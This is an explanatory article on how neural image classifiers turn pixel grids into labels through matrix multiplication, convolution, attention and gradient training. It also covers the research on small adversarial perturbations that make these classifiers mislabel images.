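# How neural networks classify images by matrix computation, and why small changes to an image can defeat them

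## Images as grids of numbers, and the failure to be explained

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks have dominated the task since 2012. A network multiplies the numbers that make up the picture by large tables of other numbers, called weight matrices, with a simple nonlinear step between multiplications. The result is a score for each label. Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices, using many labelled pictures, until the right label tends to get the highest score.

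These networks label new photographs very accurately, but they have a fault that researchers have studied for more than a decade without removing. Somebody with access to a network can alter a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, and the network will then mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Attacks on simpler programs were already known. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and others pointed out that spammers could get past a spam filter by adding innocent words to an email. Unlike the nearly invisible changes to the photographs, those added words can be seen by a reader.

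### From a picture to a vector

A digital picture is a table of numbers. In a grey picture, each pixel is a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white, so a picture 28 pixels high and 28 wide is a 28 by 28 matrix. A colour picture needs three such matrices, one each for red, green and blue. An 800 by 600 colour picture therefore has 1,440,000 numbers, an example from lecture slides for a Stanford course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026).

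Researchers often divide every pixel value by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1 and the smallest step between shades is 1/255, or about 0.004. All sizes below use this scale unless given in steps on the original 0-to-255 scale.

A matrix multiplies a vector, which is a list of numbers, so the grid has to be turned into a list, usually by reading it out row by row. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the files of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, already store each image this way, with 1,024 red values followed by 1,024 green and then 1,024 blue. The first 32 numbers are the red values of the top row. Counting rows, columns and list positions from zero, the red value in row i and column j is at position 32i + j, the matching green value is 1,024 places later, and the blue value is 1,024 places after that. The green value in row 2, column 5 is therefore at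 position 1,024 + 64 + 5 = 1,093. Flattening the grid loses no information, since anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the picture, but a pixel and its neighbour directly below end up 32 places apart.

Most of the experiments on this subject use one of three collections.

| Collection | Contents | Picture size | Length of vector | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
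| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs from the web | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 pictures in ten non-overlapping classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Researchers train a network on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000, which it has never processed. ImageNet has more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories, but classifiers usually work with a shorter list of 1,000 categories. Its pictures vary in size, so researchers crop or shrink them, often to 224 by 224 pixels, before giving them to a network.

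A picture stored as a vector is a point in space, with one coordinate per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every point in the cube, even though nearly all of them look like nothing recognizable.

### Perturbations and how to measure them

A perturbation is a second vector of the same length, added to the picture number by number. For example, adding the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) to a four-pixel grey picture with values (0.20, 0.80, 0.50, 0.10) gives (0.23, 0.76, 0.50, 0.10).

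Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value, in either direction, which here is 0.04. The L2 size is the straight-line length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Changing additional pixel values by no more than the current largest change increases the L2 size but not the L-infinity size.

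In high dimensions, a perturbation's L-infinity and L2 sizes can differ greatly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 networks trained to resist perturbations, uses the standard limits: an L-infinity size of 8/255 or an L2 size of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity size of 4/255 for ImageNet. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, about 0.031 each, gives an L2 size of 8/255 × √3,072, or roughly 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 can change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or change a single value by half the range from black to full brightness.

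Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that two points picked at random in the 3,072-dimensional cube have an expected squared distance of 512, so they are about 22.6 apart. An L2 change of 0.5 is very small by comparison.

Both measures only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05 exceeds both limits, with an L-infinity size of 0.05 and an L2 size of about 2.8, although few viewers would mind. Researchers still use these measures because they are exact and because almost any change within the usual limits leaves the subject of the picture easy to recognize.

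### Adversarial examples, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is a picture altered by a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. Suppose a program is meant to tell day from night in four-pixel grey photographs, and it returns "day" whenever the four values sum to more than 2 and "night" otherwise. A photograph taken in daylight has the values (0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.50), which sum to 2.01, so the program returns "day". Lowering each value by 0.01 reduces the sum to 1.97 and changes the label to "night". This perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.02. The altered photograph still shows daylight, as the definition requires, because if the change had turned day into night, the new label would be correct.

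Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, the highest clean accuracy Bunzel found for an ordinary network is 99.5 percent, or 50 mistakes in 10,000 pictures.

Robust accuracy is stricter. Salvatore and colleagues define it as the share of test pictures for which no perturbation within the stated limit produces a wrong label. If some permitted change alters the label of 4 of those 9 correct pictures, robust accuracy is 5 out of 10, or 50 percent. The picture that was already wrong also counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The figure means little without its limit, since a network may withstand every change of 1/255 but few changes of 8/255.

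Nobody can try every perturbation within the limit, so researchers run strong search programs, usually a set of four called AutoAttack, and count a picture as safe if all of them fail. A better search might succeed where these failed, so the measured share of safe pictures is an upper bound on the true share. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, lists one CIFAR-10 network at 75.28 percent under AutoAttack but at 73.10 percent when other attacks are included.

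The network at the bottom of the same leaderboard is an ordinary one, trained without regard to perturbations. Its clean accuracy is 94.78 percent, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0 percent. The network labels more than nine thousand of the test pictures correctly, but changing each value in a picture by at most 8 steps in 255 can produce a wrong label for essentially all of them.

### The search for the smallest change

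In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested an assumption that they thought most people in the field held without stating it. If a network labels a picture correctly, it should also correctly label any picture that is similar enough, because tiny changes to the pixels do not turn a bus into something else. They tested this by searching for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network mislabel it.

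Write x for the picture, r for the perturbation and l for some label other than the one the network gives x. The task is to find the r with the smallest L2 size such that the network assigns x + r the label l, while every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a picture. Solving this exactly is hard. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with an easier problem, to make the following sum as small as possible:

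c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is a number that falls as the network's probability for label l rises. The constant c controls how heavily the search penalises large changes. If c is high, the best solution leaves the picture nearly unchanged, and the label doesn't change. If c is low, the search reaches label l but may change the picture more than it needs to. So they used a standard optimisation method (L-BFGS) to solve the problem for a range of values of c, looking for the smallest change that still produced label l. The method can find a good solution that isn't the best one, so the distances they published are, if anything, too long.

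One of the networks Szegedy and colleagues used was AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the leading method for recognising photographs. They show pictures that AlexNet classified correctly, each beside its altered version. They also show the difference between the two, magnified ten times to make it visible. AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues stress that they picked the examples at random and did not select among them afterwards.

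The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.006508. Distortion in their paper is the root mean square change per pixel value, calculated by dividing the L2 size of the change by the square root of the number of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, this average is about 1.7 steps out of 255.

Szegedy and colleagues report that they could always make a network misclassify an image by changing it slightly, for each sample and on all the networks they studied. Besides AlexNet, these included several small MNIST networks and a network of about a billion learned numbers trained on frames from YouTube. They also estimated how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change to its input, and found that altered images made for one network often cause errors in another.

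### Chosen changes against random noise

The MNIST experiments show that not just any disturbance will defeat these networks. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to the digits with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white. A person could hardly read the results, but the classifier still got 51 percent of them right, where guessing among ten digits would get about 10 percent. Changes chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to 0 percent, with a distortion of only 0.06 for one network and 0.063 for another.

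Multiplying the standard deviation or the distortion by √784, which is 28, gives the L2 size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an L2 size of about 28, while a chosen change with a distortion of 0.06 has an L2 size of about 1.7. The noise is about seventeen times as large but does half as much damage.

Szegedy and colleagues do not name the network behind the 51 percent, so that comparison may not be like for like. In another experiment without this weakness, they trained three small networks on halves of the MNIST training set, then altered the test digits with either random noise or changes chosen for each network. The two kinds of change were almost the same size.

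| Network (units in each layer) | Error, unaltered digits | Error, random noise of 0.06 | Error, chosen changes of about 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | 100% |
| 123-456-10, first half of the data | 2.1% | 2.6% | 100% |
| 100-100-10, second half of the data | 2.1% | 2.4% | 100% |

Random noise of this size raises the networks' error by at most half a percentage point. Noise of 0.1 raises the error to between 2.6 and 2.8 percent. In a separate test, two similar networks still labelled roughly 95 percent of the digits correctly with noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen changes.

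The network that failed completely at a distortion of 0.06 was a linear classifier, a single matrix with no hidden layers and no nonlinear steps before the scores, so the failure does not require depth. It also persists in larger and better networks. According to RobustBench, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of zero still labels 73.46 percent of test pictures correctly under common corruptions, including Gaussian noise.

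Szegedy and colleagues found the result hard to reconcile with the networks' success on new pictures, and they tentatively suggested how both could be true. Adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers (fractions). Every point on the number line has fractions as close to it as you like, yet a point picked at random has no chance of being one. Similarly, an adversarial example could lie very close to almost every test picture, while random sampling almost never finds one. This analogy fits the noise experiments well, but it doesn't explain why a trained network has these failures. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often such examples occur.

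The random change and the chosen change go through the same matrices, and the chosen change is much smaller. The difference in outcome must therefore come from the pattern of each change (which pixel values go up, which go down, and by how much relative to one another) and from what the matrices do with that pattern. An explanation has to show how the same computation can tolerate heavy random noise but fail on a faint, deliberately chosen pattern.

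## From pixels to a label: the computation step by step

A trained network is a fixed calculation. The same image always gives the same scores, and anyone who has the weights can work out every number in between. Most of the calculation is one kind of step, called a layer, repeated many times with different weights.

### One layer

A layer takes a vector x and returns a vector h:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

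Here W is the weight matrix and b is the constant vector, or bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) acts on each entry separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. After training, the numbers in W and b stay the same for every picture.

W is easiest to understand one row at a time. A row w has as many entries as the input, and multiplying it by x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

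w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum is large when the picture is bright where the row has positive numbers and dark where it has negative ones. Of all vectors with the same L2 length as x, the one proportional to w gives the highest sum. So the row is a pattern, and the product measures how well the picture matches it. The product also depends on contrast, since doubling every pixel value doubles it. The bias sets a threshold. With a bias of −0.3, the ReLU outputs zero for any product below 0.3.

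*Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a small CIFAR-10 network as its example. The network's first matrix turns 3,072 pixel values into 100 hidden values (numbers computed between the input and the final scores), and its second turns those into 10 scores. The paper calls the rows of the first matrix templates. A single-matrix classifier has one template per class, but this network has 100 templates in total, and all ten classes can use them. Including biases, the network has 308,310 learned numbers.

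### Logits and softmax

The last layer has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. These outputs are the logits, one per class, and the network returns the label with the highest logit.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Li and colleagues work through an example with logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

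Softmax never changes which class is highest. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio of two probabilities is exp(difference between their logits), so a margin of 1.5 makes the top class about 4.5 times as probable as the runner-up. The word "probability" is used a little loosely here, because the formula does not guarantee that a network is right 87 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.87.

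### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a grey picture of two by two pixels, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4). Reading it out row by row gives

x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4)

The left column is brighter than the right. A network with two layers can classify such pictures as "left column brighter" or "right column brighter". Its first layer has these weights:

| | x₁ (top left) | x₂ (top right) | x₃ (bottom left) | x₄ (bottom right) | Bias |
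|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 of W₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 of W₁ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Row 1 is the pattern "bright on the left, dark on the right", and row 2 is its reverse. The second matrix, W₂, is 5 times the identity matrix, so it multiplies each hidden value by 5 without mixing them. The second layer has no bias.

The first row gives 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.4, and its bias is 0. The second row gives −0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.4, and the bias of 0.5 raises this to 0.1. Both results are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the hidden values are (0.4, 0.1). Multiplying by 5 gives the logits (2, 0.5). Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the probability of "left" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82.

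The network labels the image correctly, with a margin of 1.5. A perturbation would have to remove that margin to change the label. Two other pictures show what the ReLU and the bias do.

| Picture | W₁x + b₁ | After ReLU | Logits | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left brighter: (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (2, 0.5) | 0.82 |
| Its mirror image: (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 4.5) | 0.01 |
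| Uniform grey: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 2.5) | 0.08 |

For the mirror image, the match with the first pattern is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The correct label gets a probability of 0.99 for the mirror image but only 0.82 for the original picture, because the bias of 0.5 favours "right". The same bias gives the grey picture the label "right" with a probability of 0.92, although its columns are equally bright. The network has no label for "neither", and softmax always divides the whole probability among the labels it has.

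Other matrices would compute the same function. Doubling W₁ and b₁ doubles the hidden values to (0.8, 0.2), and halving W₂ restores the logits. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) gives the general rule that, in a ReLU network, multiplying any hidden value by a positive number leaves the output unchanged if the next matrix's weights for that value are divided by the same number. So the size of the numbers in a single matrix means little without the matrices around it.

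### What the nonlinear step adds

Suppose the network had no ReLU. Its logits would be

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, and W₂b₁ + b₂ is a single constant vector, so the two layers are equivalent to one. The same is true of any number of layers. A deep network without a nonlinear step is therefore equivalent to a linear classifier, but takes longer to compute.

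In the 2 by 2 example, the collapsed matrix has rows (5, −5, 5, −5) and (−5, 5, −5, 5), with a bias of (0, 2.5). For the original picture it gives (2, 0.5), the same logits as before, because ReLU had no negative values to set to zero. For the mirror image it gives (−2, 4.5), where the full network gives (0, 4.5). Removing ReLU doesn't change the label of either picture, or of any other input to this network, so one matrix is enough to tell left from right.

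A single matrix cannot do a slightly different task, in which the classes are "one column is brighter" and "the columns are equal". Averaging the original picture and its mirror image, pixel by pixel, gives the uniform grey picture. Any score of the form w·x + c for the grey picture is therefore the average of the scores for the other two. If the score for "one column is brighter" is above some threshold for both uneven pictures, it is also above that threshold for the grey one. A matrix with two rows, followed by ReLU, is enough to separate the classes. If we keep W₁, set both biases to zero and add up the hidden values, the sum is 0.4 for either uneven picture and 0 for the grey one.

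### Convolution as a matrix with repeated entries

Real image networks use the same layer formula, but they seldom connect every pixel to every hidden value. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, and applies it at every position in the picture. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization* writes out the smallest useful case, a 2 by 2 kernel with weights k₁, k₂ in its top row and k₃, k₄ in its bottom row, moving over a 3 by 3 picture. The kernel fits in four positions, so there are four outputs, and the layer is a matrix with four rows and nine columns:

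| Kernel position | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ |

Twenty of the matrix's 36 entries are zero, and the other 16 repeat the same four weights. Flattening puts vertical neighbours three places apart, which creates the gap between k₂ and k₃ in each row.

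For example, suppose the kernel is row 1 of W₁, so that k₁ and k₃ are 1 and k₂ and k₄ are −1. Suppose also that every row of the picture is (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), with a vertical edge between the second and third columns. The four outputs are 0, 1.2, 0 and 1.2. The pattern "bright on the left, dark on the right" matches only at the two right-hand positions, where the edge is.

When the edge moves, the matching outputs move with it. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, derives the convolutional layer from this property. A linear layer that treats every position alike and combines only nearby pixels must be a convolution.

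A colour picture has three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers often have hundreds. Each output channel has a separate kernel for every input channel and adds up the results. The full matrix is then a grid of blocks, each with the repeating structure above. For square pictures n pixels on a side, with zeros around the edges so that the output keeps the same size, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) gives its dimensions as (output channels × n²) by (input channels × n²). A common kind of layer, with 3 by 3 kernels, 64 channels in and out, and a 56 by 56 grid, has 36,864 learned weights. Its full matrix has 200,704 rows and columns and about 40 billion entries, of which fewer than 0.3 percent are nonzero. Software doesn't build this matrix, because applying the kernels directly gives the same answer far more efficiently. But the layer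 is still a matrix multiplication, so theorems about matrices apply to it.

Near the edges of the picture, part of the kernel can fall outside it. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, note that practical layers either skip these positions or fill the missing pixels with zeros. Theorists often let the picture wrap around instead, so that the pixel beyond the right edge is the first one on the left. This is an approximation, but it makes the matrix much easier to analyse.

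### Pooling and skip connections

Pooling shrinks the grid by replacing each small block of values with one number, either the largest value (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). For the four outputs above, max pooling gives 1.2 and average pooling gives 0.6. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare max pooling to "or", since one strong match anywhere in the block is enough, and average pooling, more loosely, to "and". Average pooling is a matrix multiplication, with rows such as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), but max pooling isn't, because the entry it keeps depends on the picture.

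A skip connection adds a block's input to its output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced networks built this way, called ResNets. Leaving out biases, a block with two layers computes

y = x + W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

and then applies ReLU to y. If x and the second term have different lengths, another matrix adjusts x first.

Kaiming He and colleagues used skip connections to fix a problem with deeper networks. On ImageNet, their ordinary 34-layer network made more errors than their 18-layer one (28.54 against 27.94 percent), and it also did worse on the training images. The deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find such a solution. With a skip connection, a block passes its input along unchanged if its weights are zero,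 so its layers have to learn only what to add. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03 percent, against 27.88 percent for the 18-layer one.

In a follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that a signal can pass directly from any block to any later one if nothing acts on the sum. A perturbation can also pass between blocks this way.

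The 18-layer ResNet has about 11.7 million learned numbers. The shapes in this table come from He and colleagues' 2015 paper, and the counts follow from those shapes.

| Step | Output (height × width × channels) | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224 × 224 × 3 | none |
| 7 × 7 convolution, moving 2 pixels at a time | 112 × 112 × 64 | 9,408 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | none |
| Four 3 × 3 convolutions | 56 × 56 × 64 | 147,456 |
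| Four 3 × 3 convolutions | 28 × 28 × 128 | 524,288 |
| Four 3 × 3 convolutions | 14 × 14 × 256 | 2,097,152 |
| Four 3 × 3 convolutions | 7 × 7 × 512 | 8,388,608 |
| Average pooling | 512 values | none |
| Final matrix and bias | 1,000 logits | 513,000 |

Every pair of 3 by 3 convolutions has a skip connection around it, and the counts include the small matrices that adjust x where the shape changes. The remaining 9,600 numbers belong to batch normalization, a step that follows each convolution. In a trained network, this step multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so it can merge into that convolution's weight matrix and bias.

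AlexNet, the network that labeled all the altered pictures as ostriches, distributes its weights differently. Batra's lecture slides list five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers (in which every input affects every output) of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. The first fully connected layer takes in 9,216 values, so its matrix alone holds about 37.7 million of the network's roughly 60 million learned numbers.

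### Vision transformers and attention

All the weight matrices described so far are the same for every picture. A vision transformer has such matrices, but it also computes new ones from each picture.

The network in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts the picture into square patches. A 224 by 224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and flattening a colour patch gives a vector of 768 numbers. The network multiplies every patch vector by the same learned matrix, which amounts to a convolution with a 16 by 16 kernel that moves 16 pixels at a time. It then adds a learned vector to each of the resulting vectors, called tokens, to mark its position in the picture. The network also adds one token that doesn't come from any patch, and at the end it computes the logits from this token alone.

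The tokens then go through a series of blocks that have the same structure but different weights. Each block first uses attention to mix the tokens with one another, then puts each token separately through a small two-layer network. *Transformers*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, compares these two operations to the linear layer and the nonlinear function of an ordinary network.

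Attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors, called its query, key and value. For tokens i and j, the network takes the product of query i and key j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. Applying softmax to all the results for token i gives a row of positive weights that sum to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

The new vector for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these weights. If the value vectors are the rows of a matrix V, the whole step is the product AV. This looks like any other layer, except that training doesn't set A directly. The Boston University lecture notes *Attention and Transformers* point out that in an ordinary mixing matrix, element 7 always contributes to element 3 with the same weight, whatever the two contain; in attention, that weight depends on their contents.

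Suppose there are two tokens, the single numbers 2 and 1, so d is 1, and each token's query, key and value all equal the token itself. The products for the first token are 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 = 2, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. For the second token, the products are 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The new tokens are about 1.88 and 1.73. If both tokens had been 1, all four weights would have been 0.5, so the mixing matrix depends on the input even though the learned matrices stay the same.

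Dosovitskiy and colleagues' networks run several attention calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Another learned matrix combines the results. Skip connections bypass both the attention step and the two-layer network. The two-layer network replaces ReLU with GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. Layer normalization rescales every token to a standard mean and spread before each step. This rescaling depends on the picture, whereas batch normalization in a trained ResNet uses fixed constants.

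The smallest version they describe, ViT-Base, has 12 blocks, 12 heads per block and about 86 million learned numbers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 1,000 classes, the count works out like this:

| Step | Output (tokens × length) | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into patches and flatten | 196 × 768 | none |
| Multiply each patch by one matrix | 196 × 768 | 590,592 |
| Add the extra token and the positions | 197 × 768 | 152,064 |
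| Attention, in each of 12 blocks | 197 × 768 | 2,362,368 per block |
| Two-layer network, in each of 12 blocks | 197 × 768 (3,072 hidden values per token) | 4,722,432 per block |
| Final matrix and bias | 1,000 logits | 769,000 |

Layer normalization accounts for another 38,400.

The zeros and repeated entries in a convolutional layer's matrix encode which pixels are neighbours. Attention has no such structure, so a vision transformer must learn from examples which patches are close together and whether that matters. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, which has about 1.3 million pictures, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. Training first on 14 million to 300 million pictures closed the gap, and their best transformer reached 88.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet. In its lowest layers, some attention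 heads already combined information from most of the picture, while others combined information from nearby patches, much as a small kernel does with nearby pixels.

ViT-Base has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, and each head produces a 197 by 197 mixing matrix. The 144 matrices have about 5.6 million entries in total. The network computes them again for every image, so changing a few pixels changes both the tokens and the matrices that mix them.

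## How training sets the matrices so that images are recognised

A person can choose the weights by hand for a network that compares two columns of pixels, but nobody knows how to do this for photographs. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) points out that a programmer would have to specify what countless cats have in common across different backgrounds and camera angles. Engineers instead fill the matrices with small random numbers and adjust them through training. This requires a measure of the network's error and a way to work out whether to raise or lower each weight.

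### The loss

The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. For one picture it is

loss = −log(p)

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and log is the natural logarithm. The 2 by 2 network gave the correct label a probability of 0.82 for the picture with the brighter left column, a loss of 0.20. For the mirror image the probability was 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. Spreading the probability evenly over ten classes costs 2.30, and giving the correct class only 0.01 costs 4.61. Training tries to lower the average loss over all the training pictures.

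Training minimises the loss because it responds to every small change in a weight. The number of mistakes usually stays the same after such a change, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. With two classes, the loss equals log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other logit. The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero, so a wider margin lowers it even for an image that the network already labels correctly.

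### One update by hand

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

The gradient is simple for a single matrix. Let p now be the whole vector of probabilities, let y be a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and let e = p − y. Each entry eᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with logit i. The weight in row i and column j multiplies pixel value xⱼ and adds the result to logit i, so the loss changes with that weight at the rate eᵢxⱼ. For the bias of logit i, the rate is eᵢ.

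A single-layer classifier for the left-or-right task starts with all weights and biases at zero. Its first training picture is x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), labelled "left". Both logits are 0, both probabilities are 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The error vector e is (0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0) = (−0.5, 0.5), so the gradient for the "left" row is −0.5 times the picture, or (−0.3, −0.2, −0.3, −0.2). With a learning rate of 1, the row becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and its bias becomes 0.5. The "right" row and bias get the same numbers with the opposite sign. For the same picture, the logits are now 1.02 and −1.02, the probability of "left" is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.12.

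After this update, the network also wrongly labels the mirror image "left", with a probability of 0.88. The new row is a copy of the first picture, and all its weights are positive, so any bright picture matches it. Averaging the gradients for both pictures before taking a step solves the problem, because the brightness the pictures share cancels and only the difference between them remains.

| Weights | "Left" row | Its bias | Probability of correct label, first picture | Same, mirror image |
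|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step on the first picture alone | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| One step on both pictures | (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 100 steps on both pictures | (2.45, −2.45, 2.45, −2.45) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Gradient descent has found the pattern "bright on the left, dark on the right" from two labelled examples. After 1,000 steps, both probabilities are about 0.99.

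### Backpropagation and the transposed matrices

In a deeper network, a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation works out its rate by starting from the error vector at the logits and moving back one layer at a time. For a network with two layers and hidden values h, the steps are:

1. The gradient for W₂ is ehᵀ, meaning that the entry in row i and column j is eᵢhⱼ.
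2. Multiplying e by the transpose of W₂ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each hidden value.
3. Wherever ReLU had put out zero, that rate becomes zero. Call the result d.
4. The gradient for W₁ is dxᵀ.

The entry in row i and column j of W₂ sets how strongly hidden value j affects logit i. The forward calculation adds up these effects over all the hidden values that feed one logit. The backward calculation uses the transpose because it adds them up over all the logits that one hidden value feeds.

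In the hand-made 2 by 2 network, where W₂ is 5 times the identity, e is (−0.18, 0.18) for the original picture. Multiplying e by the transpose of W₂ gives (−0.91, 0.91). Both ReLUs had positive inputs, so d is also (−0.91, 0.91), and the gradient for the first row of W₁ is −0.91 times the picture. For the mirror image, the first ReLU outputs zero, so the mirror image contributes nothing to the first row's update.

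One more multiplication, by the transpose of W₁, would give the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Training doesn't use these rates because the pictures stay fixed. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes the alternative of fixing the weights and using the same backward calculation to adjust the pixels.

Real training repeats the update many times, each time on a small random batch of pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, in batches of 128. They went through the collection 70 times, or roughly 700,000 updates, in 12 days on one graphics card.

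### What the learned matrices contain

A first-layer kernel covers a small patch of the picture in three colours, so researchers can print it as a colour image. When Zeiler and Fergus did this for AlexNet, they found very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. They shrank the kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The error on test pictures fell from 40.5 to 38.4 percent.

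Later kernels act on hidden values, so a person can learn very little from printing them. To interpret them, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards. They kept one hidden value, set the others in its layer to zero, and multiplied by the transposed kernels layer by layer until they reached the pixels. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded where each maximum had come from and put the value back there. They did this for a random selection of channels, using each channel's nine strongest responses in the test pictures.

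The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh. The fourth had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. The backward projection showed that one fifth-layer channel responded to grass in the background of pictures that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common. The early layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while the later ones needed 40 to 50.

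The pixel-adjusting method gives similar results for another network, GoogLeNet. In *Sensory Optimization*, some channels in an early layer respond most to curved diagonal lines, spots and webbing, while some in a middle layer seem to represent pointed dog snouts and the tops of screws. Networks that start from different random numbers also tend to learn similar basic features, according to research reviewed in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021).

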